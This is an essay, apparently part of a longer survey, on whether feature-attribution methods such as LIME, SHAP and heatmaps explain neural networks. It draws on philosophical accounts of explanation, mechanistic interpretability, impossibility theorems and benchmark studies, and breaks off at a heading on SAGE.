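The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains something only when it comes with a rule or suggests one. He uses the example of a window broken by a baseball. Saying that the window would have survived if the ball had been slower helps, because the listener fills in the rule that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped to the ground before reaching it, but that answer is useless to anyone who can't work out the physics.

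His definition comes from James Woodward's 2003 account of causal explanation, which philosophers call manipulationism. On this account, explaining why a variable $Y$ has the value $y$ takes a generalisation $G$, which relates changes in another variable $X$ to changes in $Y$, and the fact that $X$ has the value $x$. An intervention is a change to $X$ that leaves the other causes of $Y$ alone. The explanation is minimally adequate under three conditions:

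1. The explanation and the fact it explains are at least approximately true.
2. $G$ gives the value $y$ when an intervention sets $X$ to $x$.
3. For some other value $x'$, $G$ correctly gives a different outcome $y'$.

Buijsman turns this into a test for a model $b$ with input $X_1$. $G(X_1)$ must match $b(X_1)$ to within a chosen error $\epsilon$, and $G$ must be equally accurate for at least one other input $X_2$ that has a different output. The relevant causes are those in the model's own calculation. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the shadow explains the program's output, even though a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse.

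A heatmap fails this test because it contains no $G$. It marks the pixels that mattered, but it doesn't give the output for any other picture. The same is true of a ranking of variables by importance. Buijsman regards such information as a first step towards answering "why this output?" but not a complete answer.

LIME and SHAP are harder to judge because their scores belong to an additive formula, which can serve as $G$. Take network A and the Shapley values with baseline (0,0). At the input (1,0) the scores are (1, 0), so the formula correctly predicts that switching off $x_1$ will lower the output from 1 to 0, and the scores pass. At (1,1) the scores are (0, 0), so the formula predicts an output of 0 whichever inputs are switched off. This is correct for (0,0) but wrong for (1,0) and (0,1), where the output changes to 1. The formula fails the third condition at (1,1) because it never correctly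 gives a different outcome.

More generally, local accuracy ensures that exact Shapley values with a single baseline meet Woodward's minimum whenever the outputs at the input and the baseline differ. Whether LIME meets it depends on how large an error $\epsilon$ allows. If the weights halve with each variable switched off, LIME's linear model for (1,1) is off by 4/9 when one variable is switched off, so LIME meets the minimum only if $\epsilon$ allows an error that large.

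People usually want to know why they got this output rather than a particular alternative, and a full explanation should name both that alternative and an input that would lead to it. Buijsman also objects that LIME and SHAP don't let users specify the alternative, and he cites Watson and Floridi's observation that they often use the model's mean output instead. Network A's mean output is ½, which it doesn't produce for any of the four inputs, but a refused applicant wants to know why she didn't get a 1. The objection is slightly too strong, though, because anyone who can set SHAP's baseline can choose which input to compare with.

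The test can also exclude explanations that give rules. A decision tree usually passes, because its other branches give the outcomes for other cases. But Buijsman thinks LORE, which produces a rule for each decision, narrowly fails. For example, LORE might output a rule that the model refuses a clerk under 26 with an income of 800 and no car, and note separately that the model would approve the clerk if the income were above 900. No single rule covers both the refusal and the approval, so incomes between 800 and 900 are left unexplained.

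Meeting the minimum doesn't make an explanation good. Buijsman calls one explanation deeper than another if it answers more what-if questions, and using more abstract variables can help. He counts one variable as more abstract than another when its actual value follows from the other's but not the reverse. If a pigeon trained to peck at red objects pecks at a scarlet one, "because it was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers crimson objects. But a variable can be too abstract. "Because it was stimulating", where stimulating things include red objects, food and a tickle on the chin, is more abstract still, but it brings in possibilities that had nothing to do with this peck.

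Depth also depends on accuracy and breadth. Buijsman measures accuracy by the error in $G$'s predictions and breadth by the range of cases $G$ covers, which can span several models. For example, one image classifier recognised the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, by the fingers holding it. Fingers and tench appeared together in the training data, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to improve the classifier's accuracy. The same kind of explanation applies to a recruitment system that automatically rejects women's applications for engineering jobs.

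Relevance scores do poorly on all of these measures. Their variables are usually pixels, words or entries on a form, and each set of scores covers one output of one model. Buijsman mentions a classifier that labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. A heatmap could highlight the shovel, but a deeper explanation would be that the classifier tends to label mostly yellow pictures "banana", if further tests confirmed this.

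For network A, the deeper explanation is that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. "Exactly one input is on" is a more abstract variable than the pair $(x_1, x_2)$, and the rule is correct for all four inputs. An applicant who knew this rule could work out what would happen if she paid off either loan or both. But the rule doesn't include hidden units, and someone could find it by running the network four times. Buijsman's argument therefore counts against lists of scores but not against black-box methods in general. The evidence that people do better with deeper explanations is still limited, and he describes his recommendations as theoretical guidelines that need testing.

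### Explaining outputs one at a time

Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, want researchers to look inside the network. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), they describe most research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify the situations where people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. Kästner and Crook accept that this works for narrow questions, and they credit LIME with helping people choose between classifiers. But they object that the results don't combine into an understanding of how the network works as a whole, and so don't let anyone anticipate what it will do in situations nobody has examined.

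Their main example is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. In their account, researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. (The label in OpenAI's own demonstration read "iPod", according to The Decoder.) Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this error, presumably because few photographs show apples labeled as other objects.

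A relevance method could correctly mark the label as the part of the picture responsible for the output. Kästner and Crook argue that this does not explain why CLIP went by the label when the apple was in plain view. Researchers found a reason by studying the network's internal units. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study led by Goh (2021), describes neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text. If a unit responds to pictures of a thing and also to its written name, then writing that name on an apple can affect the later layers in much the same way as a picture of the thing would.

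Knowing about these neurons also suggests errors that don't involve names. In an example described by The Decoder, several dollar signs added to a picture of a poodle activated a neuron associated with finance, and CLIP identified the dog as a piggy bank. Nobody could have predicted this error from a heatmap of the apple.

The example doesn't show that a useful generalisation requires knowing the mechanism. After seeing the apple, an engineer could try other words on other objects and conclude that CLIP often classifies things by what is written on them. That would satisfy Buijsman, and the engineer wouldn't need to examine the network's internals. The neurons help explain why the rule holds and suggest how far it extends. But their existence doesn't fully explain why CLIP's output followed the word rather than the apple, because that also depends on how strongly each neuron affects the output.

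The example raises a safety concern. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness and point out that nobody can test such a system on every possible image. They also cite Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene in its operation. They think overseers can't meet this requirement without knowing how the system's parts work together. However, the passage they quote doesn't mention internal mechanisms, so it supports their view only if external testing can't provide enough understanding.

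### Why global methods don't answer the complaint

Kästner and Crook deny that a global explanation solves the problem merely because it concerns the whole model. They want a "holistic" explanation, which describes the functional structure that the network acquired in training, including what its parts do and how they interact. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, they state that their reasoning applies to global methods as well as local ones. In the published version, they allow that an ideal global method could in principle produce a holistic explanation, but they add that no existing method comes close.

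They give the example of partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes as one variable changes. Network A illustrates their point. With $x_1$ off, the outputs for the two values of $x_2$ are 0 and 1, which average ½. With $x_1$ on, they are 1 and 0, which also average ½. The plot for $x_1$ is therefore a flat line, and so is the plot for $x_2$. Neither plot shows the rule the network follows, even though both describe the whole model.

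Kästner and Crook's example of the kind of explanation they want is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. To find out how the network detects curves, the researchers generated the images that most strongly activated each neuron, grouped the neurons by what they responded to, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that filters for simple stripes and edges combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. They tested the curve detectors on natural photographs and artificial curves to check that the neurons weren't just recognising a few familiar curved objects. Finally, one of them set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and the new network's responses closely resembled those of the original.

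This is a much fuller explanation than a heatmap, but it is still far from holistic. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, or about one percent of the five to six million that Rabiza reports for the complete network in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Kästner and Crook call this explanation a proof of principle. It shows that researchers can explain part of a network this way, but not whether they can explain all of it.

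### Two networks with the same scores

A method that uses only inputs and outputs has a limitation that no improvement in its scores can remove. Consider network B:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

It computes XOR for inputs of 0 and 1, just as network A does, but its hidden units behave differently.

| Input | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Output of both |
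|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network B compares the inputs instead of counting them as network A does. Its first hidden unit is positive when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, its second is positive when $x_2$ is larger, and both are zero when the inputs are equal.

LIME, Shapley and permutation methods use only inputs and outputs, so they must give the two networks identical scores as long as the baseline and the altered inputs stay within these four cases. But between (0,0) and (1,1), the hidden units score 2 and −2 in network A, while both score 0 in network B.

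*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's intermediate values. "Count the inputs, then subtract two if both are on" is behaviourally faithful to both networks over the four inputs. It is explanatorily faithful only to network A, because at (1,1) it predicts a count of 2 and no unit in network B has that value. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), places LIME and SHAP on the behavioural side, describing them as explaining decisions by sensitivity or importance, without reference to how the model computes its answer.

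An obvious response is to try more inputs. At (½,½), network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. With (½,½) as the baseline, the Shapley values at (1,1) are (−½, −½) for network A and (0, 0) for network B, so this choice of baseline reveals the difference. But more inputs don't always help. The network

$$y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

has three hidden units and gives the same output as network B for every pair of inputs that are zero or greater, fractions included. Two of its units simply copy the inputs. The network subtracts $x_1$ from $x_2$ and, if the result is negative, adds enough to make it positive. No experiment on the outputs can distinguish it from network B over that range.

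Some differences between hidden units, such as the order of network B's two units, are too trivial to need explaining. But the difference between counting and comparing matters when the network is altered. If the first hidden unit is deleted, network A gives the correct output for only one of the four inputs, (0,0), and outputs −2 at (1,1). Network B still gives the correct output for three. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the input scores, because they were the same for both networks.

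The argument from identical functions conflicts with Buijsman's idea of depth. The rule "the output is 1 when exactly one input is on" covers both networks, which makes it broader and, by his standard, better. According to this argument, the same breadth makes the rule incomplete. Buijsman asks why the model gave this output, whereas the argument from identical functions concerns how the network arrived at it.

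Gauderis and colleagues warn that labels on a network's internal parts can mislead if nobody checks them against what the parts do. Matching behaviour isn't enough to confirm an explanation either. The hand-built curve detectors responded like the originals, but networks A and B also respond alike over the four inputs, so the case for the curve circuit rests on both the matching responses and the connections the researchers traced.

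### What the replies answer

Kästner and Crook acknowledge that mechanistic work takes technical skill, money and time, and that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. Rabiza adds that InceptionV1 is small compared with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and cites Daniel Kostić's view that a mechanistic explanation of such complex models is practically unattainable. Rabiza suggests that researchers can perhaps hope to understand only small, local mechanisms, much as neuroscientists do.

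Kästner and Crook reply that the same patterns recur throughout a network, so nobody has to examine the parameters one by one. Researchers may also be able to automate some of the work and transfer findings from one model to similar ones. Kästner and Crook even see an advantage in slow progress, since it would give political institutions time to respond before companies deploy these systems in important roles.

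The objection from cost has force against the two arguments that require looking inside the network, but little against Buijsman's, because a rule extracted from inputs and outputs can satisfy his definition. Cost is often a good reason to settle for less than a mechanism, but it doesn't show that relevance scores explain more than the critics think.

Another reply, and the best one to the argument from identical functions, is that people don't always want a mechanism. If a bank records each loan only as present or absent, networks A and B treat every applicant the same way, so an applicant has no reason to care which one the bank uses. But this reply fails when the inputs change. If the bank starts recording the fraction of each loan still unpaid, network A would approve someone who had repaid half of both loans, and network B would refuse her. The engineer who updates the system therefore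 needs to know which network the bank has.

Defenders of local methods can also reply that explanations serve different purposes. Rabiza contrasts developers, who may need the details of a mechanism to find errors, with laypeople, who according to Ribeiro and colleagues prefer a few weighted features. This reply answers Kästner and Crook's argument when the question is about a single output. Kästner and Crook agree that the two kinds of research complement each other.

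Buijsman also accepts that scores have uses. If a heatmap shows that a tank detector is relying on the sky, its developers can see that something is wrong without a full explanation. But appealing to purposes does little to defend the scores against his argument when the purpose is the applicant's, because she wants to know what would happen if she paid off one loan, or both. Fleisher's defence of LIME also depends on information about what changes when someone intervenes. To answer Buijsman, then, a defender has to show that the scores for one input give correct answers about other inputs.

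## What a score at one input says about the model's behaviour elsewhere

A model with a single variable is enough to show why this is difficult. Let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ climb at slope 2 until $x = 0.75$ and then fall at slope −2. For $x \geq 0$, a network with two hidden units computes $g$:

$$g(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.75).$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both output 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$. With baseline 0, Shapley values and integrated gradients give $x$ a score of 1 at $x = 1$ for both functions, because $x$ is the only variable. But if $x$ increases to 1.25, $f$ rises to 1.25 and $g$ falls to 0.5.

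The score is correct for both functions, because each output is 1 higher than at the baseline. But increasing $x$ slightly further would raise $f$ and lower $g$, so the score alone is not enough to predict the direction of change. The gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes the two functions (it is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$), but it is reliable only until the slope changes. A function that matched $g$ up to $x = 1.1$ and then rose steeply would have the same score and gradient as $g$ at $x = 1$.

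### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the same thing can happen with any attribution method that has two properties. The first is completeness, here with an average over a baseline distribution $\mu$ in place of a single baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

The second is linearity. Suppose that a model is a sum of one-variable functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. Linearity requires each variable's score to be the one it would receive if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. For a model of this additive kind, the two properties leave only one possible score:

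$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

This formula contains the function's value at one point and its average over the baseline, but not its slope at that point.

The theorems also require the class of possible models to be moderately rich, meaning that it includes models that follow any chosen straight line near the input and bend elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, because a ReLU network can add a bend with one more hidden unit. The baseline must also include some values outside the neighbourhood of the input, which it nearly always does.

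The idea of the proof is to choose the model's behaviour near the input, then change the model elsewhere so that the average gives the desired score. In the one-variable example, we can choose any slope $s$, draw a straight line from (0, 0) to $(0.75,\ 1 - s/4)$, and continue from there at slope $s$. The resulting function passes through (1, 1), so its score at $x = 1$ is always 1. Setting $s = 1$ gives $f$, $s = -2$ gives $g$, and $s = 0$ gives a function that is flat near $x = 1$.

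Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether increasing $x$ slightly will raise or lower the output. The scores are the same for $f$ and $g$, so any rule she uses answers "raise" with the same probability $p$ for both. She is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. Her two success rates add up to 1, as they would if she tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues' general result is that sensitivity and specificity, the two success rates in the worst case over all models in the class, add up to at most 1.

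The result applies to several questions that people use scores to answer. A developer may ask how the output changes as a variable moves within some neighbourhood of the input. A refused applicant may ask whether to raise or lower an entry on her form, a task researchers call algorithmic recourse. An auditor may ask whether the model responds to a variable it should ignore. In the example with $s = 0$, the model doesn't respond to small changes in $x$, yet $x$ scores 1.

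That last case shows a drawback of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy for zero gradients. The method credits the variable for the output's rise from the baseline, but in doing so loses the information that the output is now flat.

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the theorems in 2024, and later work has extended the criticism. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a regression model built to have the same average output as an earlier example for every possible set of fixed variables. SHAP uses only those averages, so its scores are the same for both examples and misleading about which variables are relevant in each.

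### What the theorems don't rule out

The theorems concern the worst case for inferring a model's behaviour from scores. A rule such as "a positive score means that more of this variable is better" may still be right about most of the networks that people train, but the theorems show that it isn't guaranteed to be, and that the scores don't indicate when it fails.

Linear models are an exception. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its score for variable $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, and anyone who knows the input and the baseline can recover the weight $w_j$ by division unless the two are equal. The weights determine how the output changes everywhere, but they are already easy to read without the scores. A post on a statistics blog, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), extends this point to explainable AI in general. It compares the problem to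 research on clustering, where guarantees required such strong assumptions that anyone could have seen the clusters by looking at the data.

The theorems do not apply to methods that are not complete, such as LIME and the plain gradient, which correctly describes sufficiently small changes wherever the model is smooth. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as overly restrictive and keeps only linearity. It chooses scores for functions that output 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, then adds them up to get scores for a full model. A method that the theorems do not cover can still fail to show how the model behaves elsewhere. For network A's applicant with both loans, LIME predicted a high chance of approval if she paid off both, but the network would have refused her.

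Bilodeau and colleagues point out that someone who has stated exactly what she wants to know can often find out by running the model on suitable inputs, and that this can work better than more complex attribution methods. For example, one run at $x = 1.25$ is enough to tell $f$ from $g$. To check whether a model responds to a variable, an auditor can change that variable in randomly chosen cases and compare the outputs. If the change affects the output in 5% of cases, an auditor who runs ninety independent trials has less than a 1% chance of missing the effect.

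Attribution methods already make many such runs. To compute network A's Shapley values at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the method needs the outputs for all four inputs, which are the complete XOR table. It then reduces them to the scores (0, 0). An applicant could answer all her questions from the four outputs, but not from the two scores. However, querying the model directly requires knowing what to ask. An image has far too many possible changes to try them all, and a heatmap may first lead a developer to suspect the snow.

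### Scores that depend on distant data

The proof works by changing a model's outputs far from the input being explained. Such changes can also affect SHAP scores, because the software usually replaces absent variables with values drawn from the whole dataset. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a flaw in a method that is supposed to be local.

The researchers demonstrate this with three groups of simulated patients. Group A has 1,000 people, and groups B and C have 5,000 each. Two measurements, $X_1$ and $X_2$, predict a response $Y$. In the first dataset, $Y = X_1 + 0.2X_2$ for everyone. In the second, only group C changes, to $Y = X_1 - 0.05X_1X_2$. The researchers then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, around whom nothing had changed. SHAP gave $X_2$ a positive score in the first dataset and a negative one in the second. LIME's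 scores were more consistent. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the trained networks with the exact formulas, so errors in training can't explain the pattern.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. If a patient asks why her predicted response is higher than average, the answer should change when the average changes, even if the change comes entirely from people unlike her. She can use the SHAP score to answer that question. If she asks what would happen if her own $X_2$ rose a little, group C is irrelevant, and a score that changes sign because of group C can't be a reliable guide.

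VARSHAP, the alternative that Gajewski and colleagues propose, replaces absent variables with random values centred on the input itself. It also changes what the Shapley formula divides up. Instead of the average output, it uses the variance of the output, so a variable is important if fixing its value makes the output less variable in the surrounding area. For a linear model with independent variables, the score for variable $i$ is

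$$\Phi_i = -w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$ is the variance of the random values.

This removes the influence of distant data, but squaring the weight also removes the direction. If the random values stay close to $x = 1$ and have variance $\sigma^2$, then $f$ gets a score of $-\sigma^2$ and $g$ gets $-4\sigma^2$. The scores correctly show that $g$ is steeper, but not that it slopes downwards, which was the difference that mattered. Gajewski and colleagues discard the direction deliberately, because they require their measure to treat increases and decreases in output alike.

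Eight versions of VARSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME were compared on handwritten digits, wine quality and Parkinson's disease data, using twelve measures of explanation quality. The best two versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with absent values drawn from the data and between 5.51 and 5.81 for LIME. However, Kernel SHAP ranked first on all three standard measures of faithfulness to the model. VARSHAP's lead came mainly from measures of how stable and simple the explanations were.

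### Tests of whether scores track the network

A score can be evidence of how a network behaves on other inputs only if it depends on the network. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it works back through the layers, kept producing similar heatmaps after the upper layers had become random. A second version of the test compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

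Passing the test is weak evidence, because a heatmap can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Later researchers, including Yona and Greenfeld, also disputed the test. Yona and Greenfeld concluded in 2021 that evaluating heatmaps by anything beyond visual inspection remained a fundamental challenge.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to measure how accurate the scores were. One test is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see how much the network's accuracy drops, but it may drop simply because the network has never seen images full of blank pixels. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. A new network trained on similarly altered images reached 63.53%,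 so most of the original drop happened because the images were unfamiliar, not because information was missing.

Their test, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore retrains the network. For each scoring method, they removed the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels from every training and test image and trained five new networks from scratch. The better the method, the more accuracy should fall. They tested 18 methods on three collections of photographs and included a random ranking and a simple edge detector as controls, since both ignore the network.

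Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking at every level and on every collection. SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, was no better than random. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than both controls. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two worked so well, but noticed that they tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

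The test measures how much useful information remains for a new network, but the heatmap was supposed to explain the old one. Citing the result as evidence that popular heatmaps are worthless, as people often have, therefore goes too far. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a heatmap that highlighted the snow would be correct. If the researchers removed the snow and retrained, the new network could learn to recognise the animals and do just as well, so the correct heatmap would fail the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network changes and that redundant information can keep accuracy from dropping until all of it is removed. The pattern of blank pixels may also reveal the label, for instance by tracing the animal's outline.

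The results of such tests still depend on what replaces the removed values. In the VARSHAP comparison, Kernel SHAP with replacement values drawn from the data ranked first on faithfulness correlation, and LIME ranked near the bottom. On another version of the same measure, labelled "black" and presumably using black as the replacement, LIME ranked first and that version of Kernel SHAP ranked last.

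### Comparison with exact scores

Removing pixels is an indirect check. An alternative is to calculate exactly what the network does near an input. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either active or zero, and as long as none of them switches, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) uses this property in a method called RENTT, which converts a network into a decision tree. Each branching point in the tree tests whether a unit is active, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that combination of active units.

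For network A, the tree has three endpoints:

| Condition | Output |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2 \leq 0$ | $0$ |
| $0 < x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ | $x_1 + x_2$ |
| $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ | $2 - x_1 - x_2$ |

The last formula applies at (1,1). RENTT calls the formula's weights, (−1, −1), the feature effects. Multiplying each weight by its variable's input value gives that variable's contribution. The contributions here are also −1 and −1, and adding them to the constant 2 gives the output, 0.

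An ordinary relevance score lacks the condition given beside each formula. With that condition, an applicant with both loans can see that reducing either one helps until the total reaches 1. So attribution can support correct inferences about other inputs if it comes with the region where it holds. The contributions are less reliable than the weights, because the constant 2 is the value the formula would give at (0,0), where a different formula applies and the network outputs 0.

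Monke and colleagues treat RENTT's scores as the ground truth and compare them with scores from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, which fixes the variables one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. The typical difference from RENTT was between 153% and 549% of the average size of the scores on regression tasks, and between 1,696% and 10,379% on classification tasks. The disagreement tended to grow with the complexity of the data. The three older methods were closer to each other, but their scores on classification tasks still differed by between 44% and 496%.

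Much of the gap from RENTT arises because the methods define importance differently. For a network trained to compute $|x|$, SHAP starts from the average output of 0.5 and RENTT starts from 0, so their scores differ by 0.5 everywhere, even though both describe the function correctly. Monke and colleagues did not adjust for this because they consider the starting value part of each method. They also accept that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison like theirs can favour the meaning its designers prefer.

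Rankings don't depend on the scale of the scores. The researchers compared how RENTT and two global methods based on Shapley values ranked variables over whole datasets. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when there is no agreement.

| Dataset | Shapley effects and SAGE | Shapley effects and RENTT | SAGE and RENTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1.000 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
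| Wine quality | 0.971 | 0.829 | 0.769 |
| California housing | 0.978 | 0.196 | 0.107 |
| Car evaluation | 1.000 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Forest cover type | 0.965 | −0.410 | −0.437 |

The two Shapley-based methods agree almost perfectly even where neither agrees with RENTT, so agreement between related methods is poor evidence that they are right. The disagreement doesn't show that RENTT is right either. Its global score weights every linear region equally, however few inputs fall inside it, which could distort the ranking on a dataset with many small regions.

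LIME, SHAP and BreakDown use only inputs and outputs, so apart from sampling noise they should score a network and its equivalent tree alike. But Monke and colleagues found that the scores often differed, and on several classification datasets BreakDown's differed by more than 200%. A likely cause is that they had pruned the tree by deleting regions that contained none of their data, which left it exact for the data but not for the altered inputs that these methods create. Another possible cause, which they suggest, is that the average scores on these tasks were tiny and made the percentages large.

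Once RENTT has built its tree, it is much faster than the other methods on small networks. Most of the networks in these comparisons had two hidden layers, with eight and four units. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, RENTT needs 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory and produces trees too complicated to read directly. The method therefore gives exact answers for small networks, but for larger ones it mainly shows what a reliable local score would have to include.

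### From one network to another

People also use scores to draw conclusions beyond the network itself. A medical researcher might use a heatmap to find which part of a heartbeat indicates a disease. *Signal or noise?* (2026) tested this with networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights were all accurate, but their heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.57 for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the trace.

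The study treats this as evidence that the methods are inconsistent, because equivalent networks should receive similar scores. But two networks can be equally accurate without computing the same function, and the heatmaps may accurately reflect that difference. Either way, the researcher can't treat one network's heatmap as a discovery about the heart.

Correlated variables make this worse. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data, a network that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_2$ make identical predictions for every real case. With baseline 0, however, their scores at (1,1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, build a general argument on such cases. If retraining can reverse which of two variables a model relies on more, no ranking of the two can both match each model and stay the same after retraining. They report unstable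 rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The argument is simple and sound, but the figure needs independent confirmation, since the work is a preprint and misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, when SHAP has both.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the scores, which gives correlated variables roughly equal scores. The average may suit a scientist studying the data, but it doesn't help an applicant whose bank used only one of those models to refuse her.

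Even a stable score may not show that a variable is related to the outcome. Suppose a blood test measures a disease marker plus some interference, and a second test measures only the interference. The best model subtracts the second result from the first, so the second variable has a large weight although it is unrelated to the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance among the methods that give such variables non-zero scores. These scores correctly reflect the model's use of the second test, but a doctor would be wrong to treat them as evidence about the disease.

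## Whether many local scores add up to an account of the whole model

The third position accepts that relevance scores start out local but holds that researchers can extend them into an account of the whole model. The most direct way is to compute scores for every case in a dataset and combine them. For example, the combined scores of ten thousand loan applicants might reveal a lender's policy even if one applicant's scores do not.

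LIME and SHAP scores are local, but not all variable importance scores are. Permutation importance, for example, gives each variable one score for a whole dataset. But such scores only rank the variables and don't show the rule that the model follows. Models with different rules can have the same ranking, and even the same scores.

### Two rules with the same average

Network A outputs 1 when exactly one input is on (XOR). Another lender might use a network that outputs 1 only when both are on (AND), which would approve the applicants with two loans whom network A refuses. The Shapley values for both rules are below, with values for absent variables drawn equally often from all four inputs.

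| Input | XOR output | XOR scores | AND output | AND scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0 | (−0.125, −0.125) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | (0.125, −0.375) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | (−0.375, 0.125) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 1 | (0.375, 0.375) |

Averaging these signed scores gives zero for both variables under both rules, because positive and negative scores always cancel when the variables are independent and the baseline is the dataset itself. Analysts therefore average the absolute values. For XOR, every absolute score is 0.25. For AND, each variable has two absolute scores of 0.125 and two of 0.375, which also average 0.25. Both networks therefore get (0.25, 0.25), although their outputs differ on three of the four inputs.

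Permutation importance, measured as the rise in squared error, does separate XOR from AND. It is 0.5 for each variable under XOR, because a wrong value always flips the output, and 0.25 under AND, because a wrong $x_1$ changes the output only when $x_2$ is on. But it is also 0.25 under OR, where the network outputs 1 when at least one input is on, because a wrong $x_1$ then matters only when $x_2$ is off. Neither global score distinguishes AND from OR, even though an applicant with one loan would be refused under AND and approved under OR.

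### Averaging SHAP values

The table's rows contain more information than their average, and the same is true of real datasets. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) used a US health survey of 14,407 people to predict the participants' risk of death over twenty years from 79 variables. Their model was a set of gradient boosted trees, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The structure of such trees let them calculate everyone's SHAP values exactly.

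The usual summary is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. A short bar could mean that a variable has a small effect on everyone's prediction or a very large effect on a few people's. When Lundberg and colleagues plotted each person's score as a separate dot, they found that many medical tests had long tails, because an abnormal result greatly raised the predicted risk for a small number of people. The dots also showed the direction of effects, which the bars omit, such as the higher predicted risk for men. The rare, large effects all raised the risk, which suggests that blood tests can reveal many causes of early death but few causes of an unusually long life.

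They also plotted each person's score for blood pressure against the blood pressure itself. Many people had a reading of 180, but their scores differed because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. The average score doesn't show this difference.

A collection of local scores can therefore show a good deal about a model if the scores are not averaged first. This supports the third position, though the model was a set of trees rather than a neural network. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that a model-agnostic method would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the basic scores for their kidney disease data, which had 333 variables.

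### SAGE and predictive power

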